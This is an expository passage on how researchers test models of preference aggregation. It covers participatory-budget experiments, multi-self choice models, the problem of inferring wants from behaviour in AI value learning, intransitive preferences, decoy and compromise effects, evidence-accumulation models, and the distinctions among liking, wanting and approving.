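Soutschek and colleagues measured tastes before asking about distributions. Designers of aggregation methods often assume people's tastes instead. For example, some cities let residents state their ideal budget and then combine the answers. To judge a method of combining them, we need to know how residents feel about budgets that differ from their ideal. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) tested several common assumptions about this in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets*.

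Suppose a resident's ideal budget splits 100 units among three issues as 50, 30 and 20. Three standard models each predict that the resident will prefer a different one of the budgets below.

| Budget | Total deviation from the ideal | Straight-line distance from the ideal | Smallest amount relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | 18 | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | 12.6 | 85% |
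| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | 86% |

A resident who minimizes the total deviation prefers the top budget, and one who minimizes the straight-line distance prefers the middle one. A resident with Leontief preferences, who looks only at the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount, prefers the bottom one. If everyone has Leontief preferences, no person or group can gain by lying under a method that maximizes the Nash product. That guarantee is of little use if people don't have such preferences.

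Some models can't be told apart however many people take part. With three issues, minimizing the total deviation always gives the same choices as minimizing the largest single deviation. Increases and cuts have to balance, so one issue's deviation must match the other two combined, and the largest deviation is always half the total. This is no longer true with four issues. If the ideal is 25 for each issue, the budget (40, 10, 25, 25) has a total deviation of 30 and a largest deviation of 15. For (35, 35, 15, 15) the figures are 40 and 10, so the two models predict different choices. Amster and colleagues found that some of their models were too similar to separate with three issues, and used four for their main comparisons.

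The researchers recruited people in Israel through a polling company and ran 67 polls. Participants stated their ideal budget and then chose between pairs of other budgets. To compare two models, a program listed the possible budgets, ranked them by each model, and kept pairs that the models ranked in opposite orders. It prioritized pairs in which each model ranked one budget clearly above the other. Each poll also had two attention checks, pairs in which one option was the participant's own ideal budget. The researchers excluded the 1,923 sets of answers, out of 5,162, that failed at least one check. The failure rate rose from 31% with three issues to 48% with five.

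The polls compared five models, two at a time, using ten questions for each comparison. Only 42% of participants answered all ten as one of the two models predicted, and allowing one mismatch raised this to about 53%. Someone answering at random would match one of the models on all ten questions only about once in 500 attempts, so the models do predict answers better than chance. The questions were also unusually difficult to predict, because the program had picked ones on which the two models disagreed. A model that fails on them could still predict most ordinary choices.

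Weaker assumptions did better. When one budget was at least as close to the ideal on every issue and closer on some, 66 of 87 participants chose it every time. But most people did not treat all deviations alike:

- Only 8 of 73 gave fully consistent answers when the same deviations moved to different issues.
- Only 3 of 61 did so when increases became cuts and cuts became increases.

In a follow-up, the researchers selected 31 people who had given two issues equal amounts, and asked them ten questions about which of the two should gain at the other's expense. Thirteen gave the same answer to all ten. For these people at least, it mattered which issue lost money, not just how much.

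The distance models still failed when increases and cuts could have different weights. If those weights were the same for every issue, a participant would have made the same kind of choice in all 12 comparisons, and none of the 65 participants did. Errors alone are unlikely to explain this, because a person who follows a rule but errs on one question in ten would still answer all 12 without error 28% of the time. However, the stated ideals may be rough, since many participants gave round figures, most often 40, 30 and 30. Rough ideals would make every model based on distance from them look worse.

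Amster and colleagues also tried to measure how people add up satisfaction over time, by asking about budgets for two years. They first checked whether people judge each year separately or want one year to make up for the other. About two thirds of 39 people consistently preferred their ideal budget in the open year to one that made up for the other year. A later poll was limited to people who did not balance the years. Most of those whose answers were fairly consistent preferred two small deviations to one large one. This conflicts with every model in which dissatisfaction is an ordinary distance from the ideal, but only if people add up their dissatisfaction across the two years.

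### When different rules predict the same choice

Good measurements do not help if the rules agree about every case in the experiment. In Moore and colleagues' medical example, a planner chooses $51 for each group over $1, $101 and $101 whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.47. To find this threshold for $\alpha$ below 1, we compare

$$1 + 2 \times 101^{1-\alpha} \quad \text{with} \quad 3 \times 51^{1-\alpha}.$$

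At $\alpha = 0.4$ these are 32.9 and 31.7, so the unequal proposal wins. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are 21.1 and 21.4, so the equal proposal wins. Choosing the equal proposal is therefore consistent with a wide range of $\alpha$.

We can narrow this down by varying what the equal proposal offers. Suppose the unequal proposal saves the groups $20, $80 and $80.

| Equal proposal saves each group | A planner chooses it if $\alpha$ is above |
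|---|---|
| $60 | 0 |
| $55 | 0.56 |
| $50 | 1.04 |
| $45 | 1.5 |
| $40 | 2 |

A planner who accepts the equal proposal at $55 but rejects it at $50 has an $\alpha$ between 0.56 and 1.04. This range includes the Nash product and excludes the plain sum and maximin.

We could know $\alpha$ exactly and still not know the planner's reasons. One planner might multiply the savings because they care about equality. Another might care only about the total benefit but think an extra dollar matters less the more a group already saves. If the second planner values a saving of $u$ dollars at $\log u$, they maximize the sum of the logarithms. This is equivalent to maximizing the Nash product, so the two planners agree on every choice between amounts of money.

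The same ambiguity affects other values of $\alpha$. Suppose a saving of $u$ dollars gives a benefit of $u^{1-\rho}$, and the planner applies an inequality aversion of $\gamma$ to those benefits, with both numbers below 1. Because $(u^{1-\rho})^{1-\gamma} = u^{(1-\rho)(1-\gamma)}$, the planner's choices depend only on

$$1-\alpha = (1-\rho)(1-\gamma).$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.75 could come entirely from diminishing benefit ($\rho = 0.75$, $\gamma = 0$), entirely from concern for equality ($\rho = 0$, $\gamma = 0.75$), or from both ($\rho = \gamma = 0.5$). More choices of the same kind will not distinguish these explanations. A researcher could instead ask planners how much difference each saving would make to a single group considered alone. Those answers give an estimate of $\rho$, which can then be used with the choices between proposals to estimate $\gamma$.

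### Unobserved selves and unobserved goals

When the conflict is within one person, we can't count the preferences as we could count the people in a group. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that models in which one person contains several selves typically have no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves, even if researchers know exactly how the selves combine their preferences.

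A dieter picks fruit when the menu has cake, fruit and yogurt, but picks cake when yogurt is unavailable. No single stable ranking produces both choices. Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule predicts both if the dieter is modeled as three selves with the same scores as the guests in the host's case A, with cake in place of curry, fruit in place of pasta and yogurt in place of stew. But a modeler free to invent selves could find other scores to explain the opposite pattern.

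These three desserts can form four menus of two or more, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to choose one dessert from each menu. Only six of these patterns are consistent with a stable ranking, one for each possible ranking. A model that could fit all 24 would predict nothing about the dieter's choices.

The number of selves needed grows with the number of "mistakes", such as the dieter's switch to cake. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that, with a further assumption about scaling, a modeler generally needs at most five selves per mistake. Models with several selves can still be useful, since a model limited to two selves can still fail, but researchers need evidence beyond the choices themselves about the number of selves. March and Gluth found such evidence when ratings and nutritional facts about food reduced to roughly two dimensions.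 The modeler also has much less freedom when a planner has three guests whose tastes we have measured.

Armstrong and Mindermann raised a more general problem, which they posed for AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They treated behavior as the result of two unknowns: what a person wants, and the procedure by which the person turns wants into actions. If a dieter always takes cake over fruit, all of these accounts fit:

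- The dieter wants cake and is good at getting what they want.
- The dieter wants fruit and always picks the option they want least.
- The dieter wants nothing and takes cake by reflex.

Watching the dieter in more situations does not help us tell the accounts apart, because we can extend each one to cover whatever the dieter does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behavior and any set of wants, some decision procedure would produce that behavior from those wants.

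When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't work here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the procedure in the first account gives the second, and this takes very little extra code. The reflex account may be shorter than a realistic account of someone's desires and biases, because it only has to describe the behavior. They concluded that we need "normative assumptions" about people's wants or reasoning, which observation alone can't supply.

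Critics reply that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since a physicist could explain all of history with a "law" that lists every event, yet few people accept that conclusion. They also argue that a realistic account of human desires, however long, might be the shortest way to generate human behavior, in which case the reflex account would have no advantage. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that simpler explanations will be chosen over sensible ones. It is weaker against the reversed account, which is at most slightly longer than the sensible one, because differences that small can depend on the programming language.

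A descriptive model that makes no claims about what people want needs only correct predictions, and others point out that it can make these without separating wants from procedure. But each entry in a preference profile is a claim about what someone wants, and so is the statement that a diner chose cake by mistake. Brain data do not remove the difficulty. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a complete model of someone's brain would help without a function to infer preferences from it.

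In practice, researchers assume that people who rate cake highly for taste mostly enjoy it, and that people usually try to get what they want. These assumptions are plausible, and people make similar ones when they judge each other's behavior. A modeler should state them, because a good fit to the choices will not confirm them.

### Building a set of cases

Suppose we want to know whether planners follow the utilitarian sum, the Nash product or maximin. We can design the experiment in five steps.

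1. *List the rules in full.* For the Nash product, this includes the starting point from which planners measure gains. For models with several selves, it includes the number of selves.
2. *Compute each rule's choice in many possible cases.* A program can do this for thousands of proposals before anyone takes part.
3. *Keep the cases in which the rules differ.* It is best to choose those in which each rule has a clear favorite, as Amster and colleagues did, so that small errors matter less. If two rules never differ, we need a new kind of case or a separate measurement.
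4. *Add cases in which all the rules agree.* Participants who get these wrong may not be paying attention, or may be following a rule that is not on the list. Researchers should therefore report how many people they exclude and whether the results change without the exclusions.
5. *Measure the inputs separately.* Researchers should ask about each option on its own, before the participants see the choices that the model has to predict.

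Three cases are enough to show how this works. In each, the planner chooses between the alternative in the table and savings of $20, $80 and $80 for the three groups.

| Alternative | Utilitarian sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 55, 55 | 20, 80, 80 | 55, 55, 55 | 55, 55, 55 |
| 45, 45, 45 | 20, 80, 80 | 20, 80, 80 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 10, 70, 70 | 20, 80, 80 | 20, 80, 80 | 20, 80, 80 |

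Each rule predicts a different pattern of choices across the cases with equal alternatives. In the remaining case, the alternative is $10 worse for every group and no more equal in dollars, so a planner who prefers it has probably misread the question. A planner whose choices match the Nash product might care about equality, or might think an extra dollar matters less to a group that already has more. To find out which, we would also need the planner to rate how much $20, $45, $55 and $80 are each worth to one group.

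## Weighing several criteria inside one person

A shopper comparing bottles of wine may find that the best one is also the most expensive. The shopper could trade quality off against price with a weighted sum, as the dieter does with taste and health, or use a voting rule and count how many criteria favor each bottle. Psychologists have tried to tell such rules apart by looking for cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and for choices that change when an extra option is added.

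### May's marriage partners

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A scale that gives each option a number can only represent transitive preferences, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that such scales fail to describe many real preferences.

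In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a rather informal experiment in which May asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

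Partner A is ahead of B on intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C on intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A on looks and wealth. A student who always prefers whoever is ahead on more traits will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen students had this cycle of preferences. The other 45 gave a consistent order, and 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent.

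If the students had tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter of the 62, or 15 to 16, would have produced a circle, so 17 is close to the number expected by chance. But only about half of those circles would have followed the majority of traits. The chance that all 17 would do so is about 1 in 131,000.

May took this as evidence that the 17 students were using majority rule. His counts also fit a different account, in which some students picked one trait at random for each pair and ignored the other two. Such a student has a $2/3$ chance of agreeing with the majority of traits on each pair, so the chance of a circle in the direction majority rule predicts is $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, and the chance of one in the opposite direction is $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$. If 14 students always went by intelligence and the other 48 picked a trait at random each time, we would expect about 14 circles in the first direction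 and about 2 in the other.

| | Expected | May's count |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by intelligence | 21 | 21 |
| Circle in May's direction | 14 | 17 |
| Circle in the opposite direction | 2 | 0 |
| Any other order | 25 | 24 |

The figure of 14 students makes the top row match, but the other rows are also close. Repeated choices could distinguish the two accounts, because a student who follows the majority of traits gives the same answer every time, while one who picks a trait at random has a 4/9 chance of giving different answers on two occasions.

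Majority rule is most tempting when criteria are hard to weigh against each other. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares two options on twelve equally important criteria and finds one of them ahead on eleven. Even choosing by such a large margin can produce circular preferences when there are twelve or more options. Someone with circular preferences who compares options one pair at a time, discarding the loser, makes a choice that depends on the order of comparison. With May's three partners, whoever enters the comparison last always wins.

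The result can also depend on how people group their information. In an example from Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, someone must choose between two applicants for a professorship, A and B, whom three advisers have compared on three kinds of merit.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
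| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each merit | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favor A overall, but B is ahead on two of the three kinds of merit. A model based on majority rule therefore has to specify which majorities people work out first.

### Tversky's gambles

Majority rule ignores how large a difference is. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule that ignores only small differences. For example, a shopper might buy the cheaper of two wines if their quality scores are within 3 points of each other, and the better one if the gap is larger.

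| | Quality score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Wine X | 86 | $10 |
| Wine Y | 88 | $15 |
| Wine Z | 90 | $20 |

The shopper prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the first option in each pair is cheaper, but prefers Z to X because Z is 4 points better. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tested whether people do this with gambles. The five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected people to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbors in the series and by the probability when they were far apart.

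Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the gambles were neighbors, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. For six of the eight, the choices they made more than half the time formed at least one circle. When Tversky asked one participant whether choosing this way might lead to intransitive preferences, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

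Tversky selected these eight people, so the experiment doesn't show how common circular preferences are. He was testing whether he could produce them reliably, and that depended on the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met his criterion with the original set, six when he widened the gaps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between prizes.

He also showed that several of these rules belong to one family, the additive difference model. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the values of two options on criterion $i$, and let the function $\phi_i$ give the importance of a difference on that criterion. A person prefers $x$ to $y$ if

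$$\sum_i \phi_i(x_i - y_i) > 0.$$

If $\phi_i$ is proportional to the difference, the model is a weighted sum. If $\phi_i$ is 1 for any advantage and −1 for any disadvantage, the model is majority rule. If $\phi_i$ is zero for small differences in quality and overwhelming for large ones, the model is the semiorder. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the weighted sum is the only continuous version of the model that never produces a circle. Genuine circles would therefore be strong evidence that people don't use a weighted sum.

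### When changing preferences look like a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argued that most of the evidence for circular preferences is not genuine evidence. In their example, a student meets his advisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time.

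She explains that she always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Her preferences are transitive on each day, and the circle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days.

Regenwetter and colleagues used a test that allows for such changes. Suppose a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, though not always the same one. Whenever C ranks above A, either B ranks above A or C ranks above B, since otherwise A would rank above B and B above C. The probability of preferring C to A therefore can't exceed the other two probabilities added together. If $P_{AB}$ is the probability of choosing A over B, this means that

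$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \leq 1.$$

For Jim's advisor, the left side is $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$, so she passes. Another student's advisor chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The left side is then 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more orderly than those of Jim's advisor.

In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality of this kind, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Each student again made 20 choices for every pair. One student broke the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. Two significant violations in 54 tests is fewer than we would expect by chance at the usual 5% level.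 The test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting about 77% of data sets simulated from choice probabilities outside the permitted range.

Birnbaum (2011) criticized this approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In a later experimental paper, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), he pointed out that mistakes can also break the inequality. Suppose someone always prefers A to B to C, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time for the pairs AB and BC and 30% of the time for AC. This produces exactly the second advisor's percentages, so that advisor's preferences could be perfectly transitive. Intransitive preferences can also pass the test. Suppose someone spends a third of the time preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a third with all three preferences reversed, and a third with the ranking ABC. They choose A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds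 of the time each, so the left side is only 2/3.

Birnbaum's remedy was to ask each question twice within a session. He counts a change of answer within minutes as a mistake, but allows that preferences may change between sessions. If a person makes a mistake with probability $e$ each time, their two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a contradiction rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Researchers can then estimate the error rate for each question separately and see which patterns of preference remain after accounting for mistakes.

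He applied the method to lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had designed to produce circles. In one set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y always pays 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If we play the lotteries separately, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who always prefers the likely winner therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which forms a circle. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students 11 such sets, and about 60% of answers to this set were circular. A person who drew a transitive ranking at random for each question would produce a circle at most a third of the time, so changing preferences alone can't explain this result. In the other ten sets, circles made up between 4% and 35% of answers. Many of the circles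 ran in the opposite direction, so a preference for the likely winner can't be the whole explanation.

In Birnbaum's experiment, 22 people answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed. Circles do occur, but most people seem to be transitive even with lotteries chosen to elicit intransitive choices. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* summarizes a review of six replications of Tversky's task, in which a simplified additive difference model fitted most people's choices very well. Many of those people had circles in their majority choices, but Jim found the same with his advisor.

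A modeler can reasonably start with a transitive rule whose weights vary from one occasion to the next, then check whether particular people's choices require a different rule.

### How an extra option changes the choice

If people choose by consulting a ranking, even one that varies, adding an option can never make another option more popular. Someone who picks wine A over B and C must rank A above B, so they would also pick A if B were the only alternative. The attraction and compromise effects can break this rule.

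Suppose wine A scores 90 points for quality and costs $30, wine B scores 80 and costs $20, and half of shoppers buy each. The store then adds wine D, which scores 88 and costs $32. D is worse than A on both criteria but better than B on quality. If 54% of shoppers now buy A, 44% buy B and 2% buy D, the increase in A's share is an attraction effect. D is called the decoy because few people want it, but its presence leads others to buy A, which is similar but better.

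The compromise effect is people's tendency to favor an option in the middle. Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that people split evenly between a camera priced at about $170 and one at about $240. When another group was also offered a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one and the rest divided about equally between the cheapest and the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share choosing the $240 one rose from 50% to about 72%.

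Attraction effects at first seemed large and easy to replicate, but *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites three papers, from 2014 and 2021, that cast doubt on how widely the effects occur. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose by value. Findings from perceptual tasks have been inconsistent, and some experiments found the reverse.

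The effect also seems much smaller in shops. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases from UK grocery stores. Inferior wines made shoppers more likely to buy similar, better ones, but preferences changed by only about 1%, and the change depended on shoppers' past purchases. A model of everyday wine purchases would lose little accuracy by leaving decoys out. The purchases are weaker evidence about the compromise effect, which needs a separate test.

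### Two selves who bargain

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, showed that a single rule could produce both effects. They treat a person who lacks a single criterion for ranking the options as two selves who bargain. Each self ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option it beats. The person picks the option whose lower score is highest, which amounts to maximin with ranks in place of benefits.

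Suppose one self ranks three cameras A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A.

| | Points from self 1 | Points from self 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

B wins because each self prefers it to one other option, while A and C are each ranked last by one self. We can also picture this as a negotiation in which each self first insists on its favorite. When they disagree, both also accept their second choice, and they settle on B. The 2009 version of the paper, *Reason-Based Choice*, notes that theorists already knew this solution from bargaining between two people, under names such as fallback bargaining.

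The same rule explains the decoy effect. With only wines A and B, the quality self prefers A and the price self prefers B. Each wine's lower score is zero, so they tie. After the store adds D, the quality self ranks the wines A, D, B and the price self ranks them B, A, D. A now wins because it beats at least one wine for each self, while B beats none on quality and D beats none on price.

The compromise effect is better evidence than the attraction effect that people put extra weight on avoiding the worst option on any criterion. If we treat the two selves as voters and use a scoring rule, A scores $1 + s$ in the decoy case and B scores 1, so A wins whenever a middle rank is worth anything. Even the Borda rule therefore predicts the attraction effect. In the compromise case, the middle option scores $2s$ and each extreme scores 1, so the middle wins only if $s$ is above one half. The Borda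 rule sets $s$ at exactly one half, which gives a three-way tie.

The model has exactly two selves, so it avoids the problem that Ambrus and Rozen found when the number of selves is unlimited, and it makes predictions that could fail. For example, adding a wine that is worse than both A and B on both criteria should make no difference, because A and B would each gain a point from both selves. The model uses only ranks, so it predicts the same effect whether the decoy costs $32 or $100. It also predicts that A wins outright, but real decoys change only some people's choices. The model would need an account of variation and error to predict how many people switch.

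### Choice as a process in time

Evidence-accumulation models build that variation into the choice itself. One example is March and Gluth's model of hungry dieters. Another is multialternative decision field theory, which Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 2001 to model choices with several options and criteria.

In the model, attention moves at random between the criteria. At each moment, the person compares every option with the average of the others on the criterion they are attending to. Suppose a shopper rates the three wines from 0 to 10 on quality and price, with higher price ratings for cheaper wines. A gets 8 for quality and 4 for price, B gets 4 and 8, and D gets 7 and 3. When the shopper attends to quality, A's advantage is $8 - (4+7)/2 = 2.5$.

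| Advantage over the average of the others | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on quality | 2.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| Attention on price | −1.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| Average if attention is equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Each option has a running total, to which the model adds these advantages as they come up. Part of the old total fades at each step, and similar options also inhibit each other. Say that 90% of a total carries over, and that A and D each lose an amount equal to 5% of the other's total. D's total is negative, so subtracting 5% of it raises A's. B is too different from the others for inhibition to matter. If we use the average advantages and leave out the randomness, the totals develop like this:

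| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Step 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −1.93 |
| Step 3 | 1.50 | 1.36 | −2.78 |

The shopper buys the first wine whose total reaches a threshold. A is slightly ahead on average by then, but attention varies, so B sometimes wins. The model explains the compromise effect with the same inhibition. The middle option inhibits both extremes, so their totals tend to rise and fall together. When both totals are high, the extremes take choices from each other, and when both are low, the middle option has little competition.

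In the example, A and B start equal and the decoy's effect grows with each step, so the model predicts weaker effects when people have to choose quickly. A fixed rule such as the bargaining model doesn't predict this. Jonathan Pettibone tested the prediction in 2012 and found that both attraction and compromise effects were smaller under time pressure.

The threshold also links choices to response times. In the simplest version, with two options and no fading or inhibition, let $v$ be the average rate at which evidence favors the better option and $\theta$ the threshold. With one unit of noise, the formulas are

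$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v\theta}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{\theta}{v}\tanh(v\theta).$$

| Strength of evidence ($v$) | Threshold ($\theta$) | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Someone who chooses the better wine 88% of the time may have a clear preference, or a weak preference and be very careful. The choices are the same in both cases, but the careful shopper takes four times as long. Response times can therefore help us measure how strongly people prefer one option to another.

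Dale Cohen and colleagues tested a model of choices and response times on a problem much like May's. According to PsyPost, they first had people compare romantic partners described by a single trait to find out how much each trait mattered. People then compared partners described by several traits. The model accounted for more than 85% of the variation. This was a stronger test than May's because it measured the traits separately.

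Several accumulation models are still consistent with the response times. In the leaky competing accumulator, which Marius Usher and James McClelland extended to attraction and compromise effects in 2004, disadvantages count for more than advantages, and totals never become negative. In a version of the linear ballistic accumulator that Jennifer Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote published in 2014, each option's total rises in a straight line without affecting the others, and the randomness comes from differences between one choice and the next. Both models can produce attraction and compromise effects, so we cannot infer from these effects whether similar options inhibit each other.

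Circular choices could rule out some models. Regenwetter and colleagues note that under decision field theory, a person can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A each more than half the time. If someone kept making these choices while their circumstances and the importance they gave each criterion stayed the same, decision field theory could not explain it, but majority rule across criteria could.

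## When enjoyment, desire and approval disagree

A dieter may crave a slice of cake and expect to enjoy it, but think they shouldn't eat it. This conflict is different from that of a shopper who weighs a wine's quality against its price, because the shopper is comparing features of the wine. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018), the AI Safety Camp post that called for a descriptive model of how people combine preferences, proposed treating desire, enjoyment and approval as separate preferences that compete with one another. Nandi worried about AI systems that learn from only one kind of evidence. A system that watches a dieter with little willpower may conclude that the dieter wants to eat as much sugar as possible, while one that relies on what people say may get false or incomplete answers.

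### Liking, wanting and approving

Nandi distinguished three types of preference and suggested a way to measure each:

- *Liking* is the pleasure a person experiences. Researchers could measure it through facial expressions, body language or questionnaires.
- *Wanting* is the motivational pull that triggers action. Researchers could infer it from what people do, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behavior to goals.
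- *Approving* is a person's judgement about what they should do. Researchers could ask people to give each outcome a number.

Nandi would then rescale the numbers to make them comparable. But rescaling cannot show that a point of liking matters as much as a point of approval. The same problem arose with Ana's and Ben's ratings of curry and pasta.

There are eight ways to combine high or low liking, wanting and approval, and Nandi found an example of each. For instance, people like and want chocolate without approving of it, and approve of working without liking or wanting it. Nandi concluded that the three types are independent. The examples show that none of the three determines the others, but the three could still agree most of the time. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting should generally be proportional to liking, with addiction the most prominent exception.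 If liking and wanting almost always agree about desserts, a model with one entry for both would predict the dieter's choices about as well as a model with two.

### Four formulas for one dieter

Nandi listed several properties that a formula for combining the three scores might have. If one option is better on all three, it should come out ahead. Approval should be able to veto an option. The formula should also be averse to inequality, so that no type of preference does much worse than the others. With $L$, $W$ and $A$ for the three scores, the candidates were:

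- *Wanting alone*, which Nandi described as a descriptive model of how people act.
- *Approval alone*, which Nandi offered as a normative model.
- *Squared shortfall*, which gives each option a score of $-(100-L)^2-(100-W)^2-(100-A)^2$.
- *A threshold rule*. If the lowest of the three scores is below −5, the option gets that lowest score. Otherwise, if approval is below 0, the option gets its approval score. If it passes both tests, it gets the average of the three.

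The invented scores below, on a scale from −10 to 10, lead each formula to a different dessert.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Squared shortfall | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 6 | **10** | −8 | −28,600 | −8 |
| Fruit | 1 | −7 | **10** | −29,350 | −7 |
| Ice cream | 9 | 8 | −3 | **−27,354** | −3 |
| Yogurt | 3 | 2 | 4 | −28,229 | **3** |

The squared-shortfall formula penalizes inequality less than it appears to. For a single score $r$, $-(100-r)^2 = -10{,}000 + 200r - r^2$. When scores are between −10 and 10, the $r^2$ term is never more than 100, so the formula behaves almost like a plain sum and ranks ice cream first because it has the largest total. If we measure shortfalls from 10 instead of 100, yogurt ranks first, with −149 to ice cream's −174. A modeler would therefore have to justify the target or estimate it from choices.

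A more serious problem with the threshold rule is that it can rank an option below another that is worse in every way, although Nandi claimed that the rule has all three properties. Suppose one dessert scores −3 for liking, −3 for wanting and 1 for approval, and another scores −4, −4 and −1. The first dessert passes both tests and gets the average, −1.67. The second fails the approval test and gets its approval score, −1, so it ranks higher. We can fix this by ranking every option that passes both tests above every option that fails one, and every option that fails only the approval test above those that fail the first test.

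Nandi thought the right formula would depend on the situation and proposed a small questionnaire study to try out the approach. The post left open which function, if any, describes what people do.

### Does wanting alone predict behavior?

If we infer wanting from behavior, the claim that wanting alone describes behavior is true by construction. A dieter who craves cake but takes fruit out of discipline gets a high score for wanting fruit.

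To test whether wanting alone predicts choice, we need a measure of wanting that does not depend on the choice we are predicting, such as a craving rating taken beforehand or how strongly the sight of cake captures someone's attention. If adding approval to this measure improves the predictions, wanting alone is not enough.

Research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, provides the best evidence that wanting and liking are distinct. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review this research, much of it their own, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas never ate voluntarily. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment. When researchers instead stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats pursued food more but didn't show more enjoyment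 of it.

Studies of people support the same conclusion. Suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, gave normal ratings of liking for sugar and milkshakes. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

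Some of this evidence cannot test whether wanting predicts choice. In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one of which delivered a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge see this as wanting without conscious desire, but the choice is itself the evidence of wanting. A study of heroin users provides a better test. It measured how strongly drug cues captured the users' attention, and those with a stronger response were more likely to relapse within three months.

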